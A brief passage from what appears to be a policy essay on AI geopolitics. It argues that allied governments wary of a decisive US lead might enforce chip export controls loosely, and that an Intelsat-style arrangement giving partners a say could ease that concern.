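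This fear could make the partners less willing to cooperate. A government that worried about both powers might prefer that neither got far ahead, and so enforce chip controls loosely or keep its own technology out of an American-led project. An arrangement like Intelsat could make this less likely if it gave partners a say in how Washington used a decisive lead.
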